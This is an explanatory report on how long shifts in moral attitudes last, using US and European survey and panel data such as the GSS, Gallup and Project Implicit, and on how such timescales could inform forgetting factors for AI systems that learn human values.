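# How long changes in moral attitudes last, and whether this can set forgetting rates for AI value learners

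## Why a system that learns values must choose how fast to forget

A value learner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that infers what people value from their judgments, choices or feedback. Developers train most chatbots this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model to give more answers like those they picked. The method needs many human judgments, which take time to collect, and the older ones may no longer match what people think.

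Suppose a learner has received the public's average judgment once a year for fifty years and gives every year the same weight. The fifty-first year then makes up about 2% of the evidence. If the public reverses its view in that year and never goes back, the new view needs fifty years to weigh as much as the old one. A learner could avoid this by keeping only the latest judgment, but then it would follow every swing. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), the latest in a yearly series of US polls, 15% of adults said that the country's moral values were getting better, compared with 29% a year earlier and 14% the year before that. A learner with a one-year memory would have doubled its estimate and then halved it.

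According to *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025), training methods that ignore changing preferences treat the changes as noise and give outdated judgments the same weight as recent ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that, conversely, a system aligned to a snapshot of people's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. No setting is neutral, since weighting all judgments equally means choosing a forgetting rate of zero.

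### The forgetting factor and its time unit

The usual way to forget gradually is to multiply the weight of all past evidence by a fixed number at every time step. This number, the forgetting factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is usually written γ (gamma) here. A fresh judgment has weight 1, a judgment one step old has weight γ, one two steps old has weight γ², and so on. Son and colleagues apply this weighting when training language models, so that at the present time T, a comparison someone made at time t has weight γ^(T−t−1). The method is much older than chatbots. Control engineers use it to track machines whose behaviour drifts, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values for systems that change slowly.

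Two other numbers make γ easier to picture. The half-life is the time after which a piece of evidence has half its original weight. Since the weight after n steps is γⁿ, setting γⁿ = 0.5 and solving for n gives

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(γ).

The effective window is the total weight of all the evidence, counted in fresh judgments. If one judgment arrives at each step, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … comes to

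effective window = 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the half-life is about 6.6 steps and the window is 10 steps. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) gives the same window for this setting. The word "window" is a little misleading, because evidence older than that still counts. Evidence ten steps old has 35% of its original weight, and evidence twenty steps old has 12%.

A forgetting factor γ determines how long a system remembers only if the length of a step is specified. If a step is a year, γ = 0.9 means a half-life of 6.6 years and a window of ten years. If a step is a month, the same γ means a half-life of 6.6 months and a window of ten months. After one year, the learner with yearly steps still gives a judgment 90% of its original weight, while the learner with monthly steps gives it 28%. A developer who wanted the slower learner but updated it monthly would have to set γ to about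 0.991.

| γ per step | Half-life in steps | Effective window in steps | Half-life, monthly steps | Half-life, yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 month | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 6.6 months | 6.6 years |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 13.5 months | 13.5 years |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 5.7 years | 69 years |

The textbook range alone, 0.95 to 0.99, runs from a little over a year to a human lifetime, depending on the unit.

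Some authors write the same rule as a learning rate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate personal assistants that each keep a model of their user's values. At every step the model moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values, which is equivalent to γ = 0.9. (The paper uses the letter γ for something else.) If the user's values drift at a constant speed, the model lags by that speed divided by the learning rate, which here is ten steps' worth of drift. Faster learning shortens the lag, but *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) notes that choosing a forgetting factor for quicker estimation also makes the estimate more sensitive to measurement noise. The newest step supplies a share of 1 − γ of the total weight, so one odd result moves the estimate by a tenth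 of its error when γ = 0.9 and by half when γ = 0.5.

Son and colleagues derive the formula γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) for choosing γ, where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of adjustable parameters in a simplified model, and B is an upper limit on how far people's preferences move in total over the period. The effective window is then √(dT/B), so a designer who assumes four times as much drift gets a window half as long. But the designer has to supply B. B also counts all movement, so if opinion shifts by five points and then shifts back, that counts as ten points of drift. Two populations could therefore have the same B even if one had changed its values permanently and the other had returned to its original ones.

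The experiments in the same paper do not fill the gap, because their drift is artificial. In one, the researchers used survey answers from different countries to shift a simulated public's preferences over 100 steps, from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. A language model trained with γ = 0.95 then predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for models trained with equal weights. When preferences switched suddenly and late, the advantage reached 20 percentage points. For one dataset, the researchers calculated γ from the step at which the switch took place, which they knew from designing the simulation but an ordinary developer would have to estimate. The results are good evidence that discounting helps when preferences have really changed and stay changed. However, the steps do not correspond to months or years, and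 the tests do not include preferences that change and later return to what they were.

### Where the evidence on real opinion comes from

Estimating actual timescales requires surveys that have asked the same questions for a long time, and most of these are American. The longest-running is the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. Marsden and Smith (2016) describe its design in *Overview*. The survey ran almost every year until 1993 and has run every second year since 1994, questioning adults who live in households, which excludes those in prisons, barracks or student dormitories. It covers many topics, including abortion, civil liberties, gender roles, sex and relations between ethnic groups, and repeats its core questions word for word, on the principle that "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure".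 The 2024 round had 3,309 respondents, according to *modesequence*, a documentation page for the data. Interviewers used to ask nearly all the questions in person. Since the pandemic, many people have answered on the web instead, as NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) explains, and fewer of the people NORC approaches agree to take part.

The GSS is mainly a repeated cross-section, which questions a new random sample each round. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020), in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*, call this the best design for measuring change in a whole population, and report that most of the change the GSS has recorded is gradual. But researchers cannot tell from this design who changed. If approval of something rises from 40% to 50%, a tenth of the public may have changed their minds. The same rise could occur without anyone changing their mind, if older people who disapproved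 died while younger people who approved came of age. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a panel, a survey that questions the same people several times. Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS included three panels, each with three interviews two years apart. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used these panels to examine, for more than 500 questions, whether changes in people's answers lasted or their answers moved back towards a personal baseline.

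Gallup's poll is smaller and more frequent. Every May, Gallup telephones a new random sample of about 1,000 adults. The margin of error in 2026 was plus or minus four percentage points. Since 2002, Gallup has asked about the state and direction of the country's moral values. It also asks whether each of about 20 practices, such as birth control and gambling, is morally acceptable or morally wrong (Catholic World Report, *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*, 2026).

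Pew Research Center, by contrast, relies on a standing panel. *The American Trends Panel* describes this group of roughly 10,000 adults, which Pew set up in 2014 by random selection and adds to every year. Pew usually sends out one or two surveys a month, many to only part of the group. People who regularly answer questions about a topic may become more interested in it and begin to answer differently. Pew calls this weakness of panels "panel conditioning" and says most studies find no serious effect.

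Unlike all of these, Project Implicit relies on volunteers. Visitors to its public website, open since 1998 according to *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists*, choose a test on a topic such as race, sexuality or age. The main task measures how quickly they sort words and pictures when one group shares a key with "good" and another with "bad", and then when the pairings are swapped. Researchers take the difference in speed as a sign of an implicit attitude, an association that a person may not report when asked. Visitors also state their preference openly and give details such as age and education. Xu, Nosek and Greenwald (2014), in *Psychology data from the Race Implicit Association Test*, published 2.36 million scores from the race test alone, and Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed 9.5 million American sessions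 on seven topics from 2007 to 2024. With this much data, researchers can estimate attitudes for every month, which no national survey of moral attitudes can match. But two-thirds of the visitors were women and their average age was 30. Charlesworth and colleagues reweight the data to keep the demographic mix constant from month to month, though no weighting can fully correct for whatever leads people to visit the site.

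How often a survey is repeated limits which changes it can detect. Gallup usually asks once a year whether moral values are getting better or worse, but in 2004 it asked twice. The share answering "getting better" was 16% in May, 27% in November and 16% again the following May. Without the November poll, the record would show no change between the two Mays.

### Lasting shifts, temporary swings, fads and panics

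This report calls a movement like that one a *temporary swing*, meaning a real change in average opinion that later returns most of the way to its earlier level. A *lasting shift* is a change in average opinion that persists after the event or campaign that accompanied it has ended. The first definition says "real" because poll results can also change when opinion has not, through chance in who was sampled or through careless answers.

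The terms "fad" and "moral panic" describe episodes among people more than the path of an average. A *fad* is a practice or idea that part of a population takes up quickly and soon drops. *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, a 1926 textbook, describes fads of thought as well as of action, and says they die out for lack of support. The sociologist Joel Best gave the US broadcaster VOA the standard example of the hula hoop, which came and went within four or five months. A fad that short could begin and end between two of Gallup's May polls, and one that only a small minority joined might not move a national average. A *moral panic* is a sudden, widely shared and disproportionate alarm about a group or practice that people see as a threat to social values. Whether the alarm is disproportionate depends on the actual danger, so a survey that measures only the alarm cannot establish that a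 panic took place. A panic may change opinion temporarily or permanently, so calling an episode a moral panic does not establish how long its effects last.

These definitions work only in hindsight, because nobody can classify a change until attitudes have returned to where they were or the change has outlasted whatever prompted it. Many of the most interesting changes have done neither yet. If approval of some practice has risen for twenty years and is still rising, the change has a lifespan of at least twenty years. Statisticians call such a duration censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. A researcher who averages unfinished trends as though they were complete will underestimate how long changes last, and one who assumes the trends will continue may greatly overestimate it.

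The second mistake is easy to make. On Project Implicit, openly stated biases on six topics fell from 2007 to 2020, and so did several of the implicit ones. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, the previous paper in the series, reported that the later part of that record had also largely followed earlier forecasts. In 2020 it would have been reasonable to call the decline lasting, but Charlesworth and colleagues found that the trends stalled or reversed from 2021. Support for same-sex marriage, for years the usual example of a permanent change, is also lower than it was several years ago, according to FOX6's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). Four years of rising bias could be the start of a long trend or a temporary swing, and data that end in 2024 are not enough to tell which.

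A moral change can last without being correct. A prejudice can persist for centuries, and a short-lived wave of sympathy for its victims may be the better moral view. Tomašev and colleagues' simulated users do better when they keep up with their surroundings, but the researchers say this is not an ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The same difficulty arises with individuals. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating the exercise in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes of mind, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention. Participants' choices alone did not show why they had changed their minds, so they were not enough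 to determine whether the system should follow the earlier preference or the later one. The researchers concluded that a learner would also need to know people's reasons.

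## How much measured change is error or a passing answer

A poll result can move when nobody has changed their mind. The simplest cause is chance: a pollster who questions 1,000 people will sometimes reach slightly too many who approve of a practice and sometimes slightly too few. If a share p of the public approves and the pollster picks n people at random, the typical size of this error, which statisticians call the standard error, is

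standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.24 points, because both polls contribute error. Researchers usually accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which here means a difference of at least 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4 points.

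If approval of a practice rises by 1.7 points a year, two polls have to be about 2.6 years apart before the expected difference reaches the 4.4-point threshold, or about nine years apart if approval rises by only 0.5 points a year. Even these figures are optimistic, because when the true change is exactly 4.4 points, the measured change falls below the threshold half the time by chance. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the trend has to wait until opinion has moved by 6.3 points.

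Real polls are also less precise than the formula suggests, because pollsters add error when they weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. Gallup's margin of error is four points, while the formula would give 3.1 for samples of the same size. With a margin of four, two polls must differ by 5.7 points before the difference exceeds what sampling error would explain.

Pooling polls shortens the wait, because errors in different polls partly cancel. Averaging four polls from the same month halves the standard error, so two such averages can be half as far apart in time and still show the same trend. A researcher can also fit a straight line through a whole series, which uses the polls in the middle as well as those at the ends. The slower trend then shows after seven years instead of nine with one poll a year, and after little more than three years with one poll a month.

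| Polls of 1,000 people, opinion near 50% | Trend of 1.7 points a year | Trend of 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two polls | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Two polls, for an 80% chance of detection | 3.7 years | 12.5 years |
| Two groups of four polls | 1.3 years | 4.4 years |
| One poll a month, straight line | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |

Slow changes are therefore much harder to distinguish from chance than fast ones. The share of Americans who told Gallup that moral values were getting better fell by 14 points between 2025 and 2026, at least three times what chance would plausibly produce. But a change of half a point a year may have to continue for most of a decade before two polls can confirm it. By then, a learner with a half-life of one year gives the first poll about one five-hundredth of its original weight.

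### When the survey changes and opinion does not

Pooling polls cancels only errors that differ from poll to poll. If every pollster misses the same kind of person, the average of a hundred polls will still be wrong. A constant bias does little to distort a trend because it affects every poll alike, but a bias that changes over time can distort it.

Most people whom pollsters contact do not answer, and their willingness to answer may depend on how well their side is doing. Suppose the public is evenly divided, and a good week makes one side two percentage points more likely to respond than the other. If the response rates are 61% and 59%, the poll will show 50.8% support for the side that had the good week. If they are 18% and 16%, it will show 52.9%. The same gap causes a larger error when fewer people respond.

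The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues argued in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that many apparent swings in US election polls come from changes in who responds. They followed a large panel of Xbox users through the 2012 presidential campaign. Barack Obama's support seemed to fall sharply after his first debate with Mitt Romney, but most of the fall disappeared once the researchers adjusted for party, because Democrats had become less likely to answer. The same adjustment would help less on a moral question that divides people within parties.

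Non-response is unlikely to explain all of Gallup's swing on moral values. If nobody had changed their mind, the share saying values were improving could have risen from 14% to 29% only if people with that view had become two and a half times as likely to take part, relative to everyone else. Nearly all of that increase would then have had to disappear within a year.

A change in survey method can cause a more lasting error. In 2021 the pandemic ruled out home visits for the GSS, so NORC wrote to households and asked them to answer on the web. Some people took the survey by phone instead, according to Christian Today's *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID?* The response rate fell from about 60% to 17%. In the same round, several measures of personal faith that had been steady or falling slightly "fell off a cliff", as the sociologist Michael Hout put it in an interview that Word&Way also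 carried. In *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) traced the apparent collapse to the absence of the most religious people and concluded that the new method had created a false impression of rapid decline.

People may also answer differently when no interviewer is listening. The American Bible Society and the research firm Barna compared phone and online answers about Bible reading and found that people overstated their reading to a human interviewer, sometimes by a lot. According to Christianity Today (2021), the two organizations threw out the phone data and ran 3,000 more online surveys. Pew Research Center (2021) found much lower church attendance in its online panel than in its telephone polls, and warned that the gap makes it much harder to track change. The online answers may well be more truthful, but anyone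 who joins the phone series to the online one will see a sudden loss of religion where the method changed.

A change in how answers are collected is a worse problem for a value learner than sampling error. Sampling errors scatter around the truth and partly cancel as data accumulate, but a new method moves all later answers in the same direction. Because this movement never reverses, it looks the same as a lasting change in attitudes. To recognise it, developers need to know how each answer was obtained and, ideally, to have data from a period when both methods were in use.

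People also tend to give approved answers to moral questions. If a tenth of the public always hides an unpopular view, surveys understate support for it but still measure the trend correctly. If hiding becomes more common while private opinion stays the same, surveys show a change when only what people will admit has changed. It is less clear whether a learner should ignore such a change, because what people feel able to say in public is part of a society's morals.

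### Whether people keep their new answers

Even if the sample is sound and a person gives a different answer from last time, the new answer may be a mistake or reflect a passing mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for this using the GSS panels, whose three interviews were two years apart.

They compared two accounts of how people answer. Under the *settled dispositions model*, adults' answers vary around a fixed personal baseline to which they return:

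yₜ = U + νₜ,

where yₜ is a person's answer at time t, U is the baseline and νₜ is whatever disturbs the answer on that occasion. Under the *active updating model*, a change in a person's answer carries over to later answers:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ.

To see the difference, take an invented respondent who rates some practice 2 out of 7 for acceptability, and two years later rates it 4. If she has a fixed baseline, both answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess for her third answer is their average, 3. If she has changed her mind, the first answer is out of date and the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two possibilities in one equation:

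E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

E(y₃) is the expected third answer and α is a constant. The number β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be 0 if everyone answered at random. The number φ (phi) is the second answer's share of the predictive weight, and the rest goes to the first answer. If α = 0 and β = 1, the equation predicts a third answer of 3 for the invented respondent when φ = 0.5, and 4 when φ = 1. So a φ near 0.5 suggests a fixed baseline, and a φ near 1 suggests lasting change.

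The first answer is one two-year step older than the second, so the forgetting factor γ is the ratio of their weights, (1 − φ)/φ. Setting φ = 0.5 gives γ = 1, which means no forgetting. With φ = 0.6, γ is about 0.67 per two-year step, a half-life of 3.4 years.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items, mostly attitudes but also some habits such as church attendance. They found no sign of updating in 75 of them, about 40%. The other 108 showed some, but φ was only between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183 items.

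In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, 2,259 people were asked three times whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If all of them had a fixed baseline, about half, or 129, would be expected to repeat the second answer at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This may be an undercount, because the expected 129 already include about half of the people who changed for good. If those people always keep the new answer and the others keep it half the time, 37 people changed for good. That is still only 1.6% of the sample, on an item whose φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the others.

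The evidence for lasting change was even weaker on whether abortion should be legal for any reason. In *Nobody (really) changes*, Kiley reports that 424 of 2,297 people changed their answer and 227 of them kept the new one. The number expected by chance was 212, and a difference of 15 could easily be random.

Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting changes in fewer than 1% of people on most items, and in no more than 5% on any item. If 1% of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, average opinion would move by half a percentage point a year, a trend that takes two polls nine years apart to detect.

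Vaisey and Kiley returned to the same questions in 2021 with structural equation modelling, which fits equations to all three answers instead of predicting only the last. They analysed each panel separately and, for each of the 536 combinations of item and panel, compared the best versions of the settled and updating accounts, penalising models with more adjustable parameters. The settled account did better in 71% of cases and the updating account in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Among items that appeared in all three panels, 69 were settled every time and only three showed updating every time. Those three were reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is a moral judgment. Questions about gender and civil liberties were among the most settled.

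An attitude described here as "settled" can still vary in the short term. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 items from ten panels and found that stable long-run averages often concealed much short-term instability, although some people held firm on every issue. Most of this individual variation cancels out in a national average, and the standard error of 1.6 points already allows for it. But a passing mood shared by millions of people does not cancel out, however large the sample.

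The panel data therefore support a long memory for a system that learns one adult's values. Someone's answer from four years ago is usually about as informative as their answer from two years ago. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a system that learns the public's average view, because that average can change through cohort replacement even if no adult changes their mind.

### What a four-year panel can miss

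Kiley and Vaisey's test can miss a lasting shift that everyone shares, which is the kind of change that matters most to an AI value learner. If everyone moved up one point on the seven-point scale after the first interview and stayed there, the constant α would absorb the whole movement and φ would not change. The 2021 method can also classify answers as "settled" despite such a shift, because one version of its settled account lets the average answer differ between interviews. However, Vaisey and Kiley also tried a stricter model with no updating and no movement in the average, and it fitted 83% of the item-panel combinations acceptably. Large shared shifts must therefore have been uncommon on these questions between 2006 and 2014.

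The interviews were also too far apart to show how quickly people return to their baselines. If a disturbance has a half-life of six months, about 6% of it remains after two years. The figure is 25% for a half-life of one year and 50% for two years. An item with φ near 0.5 could therefore reflect moods that last an afternoon or several months, though probably not ones that take many years to fade. Even that upper limit is uncertain, because errors such as misreading a question pull φ towards 0.5 whatever people think.

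A high φ also doesn't show how fast attitudes change. Vaisey and Kiley say that the corresponding parameter in their own model detects updating but doesn't measure its rate. In the earlier method, a few people who change a great deal can raise φ even if most people's changes are small and temporary. Sometimes φ is high because the thing people were asked about has changed, rather than the people themselves. The item with the highest φ was confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Its φ was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel, when a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the 2010 to 2014 panel, when the president stayed the same.

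The exceptions on gay rights are harder to dismiss as error or passing answers. All six gay rights items showed updating in Kiley and Vaisey's analysis, at a time when leading Democrats and some Republicans were coming out in favour of same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana also became considerably more liberal in those years, but there was little sign that individuals had changed their minds, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to cohort replacement.

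This limits what a developer can infer from the 71%. The figure gives equal weight to every survey question, and most were not under major public debate at the time. A developer who set one forgetting rate from the typical question would have chosen almost no forgetting, and the system would have lagged on gay rights, where many people really were changing their minds. Kiley and Vaisey also found that on a few items, including whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, only respondents aged 30 or younger showed lasting change.

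### Longer panels and a rival explanation

The sociologist Philipp Lersch argued in 2023 that the four years covered by the American results were too short, and tested this on 428 items from five countries, in panels lasting between 3 and 36 years. Instead of assuming a fixed baseline, Lersch's model let each person's answers rise or fall in a straight line over the years. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, this model fitted best for 297 items and the fixed baseline for 112. Most items therefore showed lasting change, but it was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this would be a change of about 3.5 points in a decade, too small for two polls of 1,000 people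 to detect reliably.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides had been disagreeing about whether people change when the useful question was how much. They split the variation in people's answers into three parts: stable differences between people, V(D); lasting change within people, V(C), again along a straight line; and a remainder made up of error and passing answers. Their main measure leaves out the remainder:

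ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D)).

Across 609 items from seven panels in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States, the median ω was 0.094, meaning that lasting change during the panel accounted for about 9% of the systematic variation on a typical item. The highest ω was 0.26. Questions about gender roles and civil liberties tended to have very low values, while the items with the highest values were mostly about particular leaders or parties, personal finances and satisfaction with life.

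The remainder is the most direct estimate of how much measured change is error or a passing answer. It typically made up 22% to 37% of the variation in answers, compared with 3% to 8% for lasting change. Taking the middle of each range, about a sixth of the movement in people's answers over time was lasting. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the model counts only steady movement in one direction as lasting. If someone changed their mind suddenly, or changed it for five years and then changed back, part of that real change would count as noise. Lasting change also made up a larger share when the researchers followed a question for longer, as one would expect if small changes add up.

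The cause of the lasting change is less clear. Lersch attributes it to new experiences and social roles that move people off their old course. Keskintürk (2024) tested this in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, using 40 measures of political belief from German, Swiss and British panels lasting 11 to 36 years. He compared people before and after six events (marriage, the birth of a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement) with others who had not gone through them, and found no substantive effect. If these events don't change political views, a system has little reason to discard what it has learned about a user's politics when the user marries or retires.

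*Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (la Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025) applied the structural equation test to trust in doctors, judges, politicians, the military and the police in the Netherlands, and found that adolescents differ from adults. Among pupils who were 12 to 14 at the start, the updating model fitted best for every institution except judges. Among adults aged 20 and over, the settled model fitted best for all five. Small samples can favour the settled model, which weakens the results for the 194 people aged 16 to 19, but the 1,800 people aged 45 to 64 gave the same result as the other adults.

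The Dutch data also show that settled attitudes can undergo real, temporary changes. Trust in politics jumped when the pandemic began in 2020 and dropped sharply in 2021. Adults' trust still fit the settled model, which allows a whole population to shift as long as individuals later return to their baselines.

The most fundamental objection is that the baselines may not exist. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, begin with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. An urn that yields several black balls early on will go on yielding mostly black, as if it had been biased towards black from the start, although every urn started the same. The researchers prove that no statistical test can distinguish the results from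 those of urns with fixed but different proportions of black balls.

The same holds for opinions. In the simplest case, where baselines and disturbances vary equally, the settled dispositions model produces exactly the same data as this rule:

yₙ = ((n − 1)/n) × (average of earlier answers) + √(1 + 1/n) × νₙ.

Under the rule, nobody has a baseline. People's early answers differ by chance, and each later answer stays near the average of that person's earlier ones. Only the disturbances shrink over time.

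If people's answers only varied around a fixed baseline, the order of those answers would not matter. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that it does. Using a long-running American household panel, they counted how often each person's answers stayed on the same side of that person's usual level from one interview to the next, then shuffled the answers 10,000 times. The real answers formed longer runs than any of the shuffled sets. The result was the same for all 25 items with enough respondents to test separately. Answers close together in time are therefore more alike than answers far apart, which a slowly moving baseline could explain but a strictly fixed one cannot.

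The fixed-baseline model and its twin, in which each answer builds on earlier ones, give the same forecast from the same record, so the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction alone. It matters when something pushes people's answers, such as a campaign or an AI system's advice. If people have fixed baselines, the effect of a push wears off completely, but if each answer builds on earlier ones, the push shifts the average that later answers follow, and part of the effect is permanent.

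## Long survey trends: their speed, their causes and their reversals

Average opinion can move for decades even if every adult keeps the same view for life, because young people with different views replace those who die. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. The alternative is within-cohort change, where a cohort's average view shifts as its members grow older and live through events.

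### How fast replacement can move an average

The yearly effect of replacement depends on two quantities:

change per year = r × (E − L),

where r is the share of adults replaced each year, E is approval among the people entering adulthood and L is approval among those who die. Suppose that 2% of adults are replaced each year, and that 70% of the newcomers approve of some practice compared with 30% of those who die. The gap is 40 points, so the average rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points a year. After ten years approval is eight points higher, though nobody has changed their mind.

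Real gaps are often smaller. In the 1972 GSS, 42% of Americans said public libraries should ban communist books. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, 55% of people born before 1928 supported a ban, compared with 37% of those aged 27 to 44 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups was 30 points, enough to lower support by 0.6 points a year as people in the oldest group died and newcomers with the youngest group's views came of age. Later, when more of the deaths were in the middle group, the gap was only 12 points and the effect 0.24 points a year. Support actually fell to about 25% over 47 years, or 0.36 points a year. Within each group, opinion was almost the same at the end as at the start.

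Replacement also keeps changing average attitudes long after generations have stopped diverging. The clearest example in Hout (2022), *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, is sex before marriage. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. People then kept their views, and later generations largely shared those of the 1954 cohort. Generations had therefore stopped diverging by the mid-1970s, but the national average kept moving for decades as older people died. The youngest people born before 1954 are now about 73, so a little of that movement is still to come.

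If 2% of a country's adults are replaced each year, replacing all of them takes about fifty years. The resulting trend in attitudes is slow and smooth. It is also hard to reverse, because newcomers would have to become less approving than the people who are dying, not merely less approving than those a few years older.

### Dividing a trend into its two parts

A survey that questions new people each time can't show whether any individual changed, but it does record when people were born. Researchers can therefore compare, say, people born in the 1950s who answered in 1980 with people born in the 1950s who answered in 2010. A common way to do this for all ages at once, which the sociologist Glen Firebaugh proposed in 1989, is to fit the equation

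approval = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year).

Here b is the yearly change among people with the same year of birth, and c is the difference between people born one year apart. The two parts of the trend are then

within-cohort change = b × (length of the period),

replacement = c × (rise in respondents' average birth year).

For example, if approval is half a point higher for each later year of birth, and the average respondent in the last survey was born 30 years after the average respondent in the first, replacement accounts for 15 points.

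Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to almost 40,000 GSS interviews. The share of Americans who thought sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Within-cohort change contributed 27.2 percentage points of this rise, and cohort replacement contributed 17.4. These don't quite add up to the total because straight lines fit the data only approximately. They also divided the record into three periods, which are more informative than the total. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from their figures.

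| Period | Within-cohort change, points | Replacement, points | Within-cohort change per year | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 | −0.26 | +0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +0.87 | +0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +1.31 | +0.51 |

Cohort replacement always moved the average toward acceptance, but never by much more than half a point a year. Change within cohorts was much less regular. Until 1991, each generation was becoming less accepting, which almost exactly cancelled the effect of replacement, so the national average barely changed. Then the same generations became more accepting, and by the last period their attitudes were changing more than twice as fast as replacement alone would have moved the average.

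A well-known weakness of the method is that it cannot fully separate the effect of getting older from the effects of the times and of belonging to a generation, because someone's age is the survey year minus their birth year. If people grow less permissive with age, that effect is split between the two components. Generations also differ in their make-up. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, ethnicity and a few other characteristics, the replacement part shrank by 46% over the whole period, while the within-cohort part barely changed. Much of the apparent effect of growing up in a more tolerant time may therefore come from younger generations being, for example, better educated or less religious.

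### Is same-sex marriage typical?

Hout examined 283 GSS variables, including every suitable question the survey had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. They covered behaviour and identity as well as attitudes. To decide whether a trend was liberal or conservative, Hout checked which answers self-described liberals tend to give and whether those answers had become more common.

The most recent generations were more liberal than the oldest on 62% of the attitudes and more conservative on only 5%. Within generations, 51% of the attitudes had become more liberal by 2018 and 11% more conservative. (The rest had not changed or had no political leaning.) James Davis, the founder of the GSS, called differences between generations the "climate" and changes within them the "weather". Both had been mostly liberal over the half-century. The exceptions include some of the most heated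 questions in American politics, such as abortion, which ranked 237th of the 283 variables for total change.

In Hout's analysis, birth year predicted individuals' answers better than survey year did for 195 of the variables, or 69%. This doesn't show that replacement caused most of the change on those questions. Old and young people disagree within every survey, so birth year can be a good predictor even where replacement has added little to the trend. On the morality of same-sex relations, for instance, birth year was the better predictor, but Kranjac and Wagmiller found that within-cohort change had added more points than replacement had.

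Support for legalising marijuana is a useful check on the panel evidence. It fell in every generation during the 1980s, to 17% in 1987, and then rose to 67% by 2018, an average of 1.6 points a year. If 2% of adults are replaced each year, replacement alone could produce this rise only if newcomers were 80 points more supportive than the people who were dying. But Hout found little difference between people born in 1954 and those born later. Many adults must have changed their minds, even though Kiley and Vaisey attributed the change between 2006 and 2014 mainly to replacement. The results most likely conflict because Kiley and Vaisey's test can miss a shift that everyone shares.

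### Same-sex marriage: 26 years of rise and a recent fall

Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, when 27% of Americans thought it should be legally valid. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* reports that support was 42% in 2004, passed 50% for the first time in 2011 and reached 61% in 2016, about a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. It peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. The rise took 26 years and averaged 1.7 points a year. The pace was steady, at 1.9 points a year until 2004, 1.6 from 2004 to 2016 and 1.7 from 2016 to 2022.

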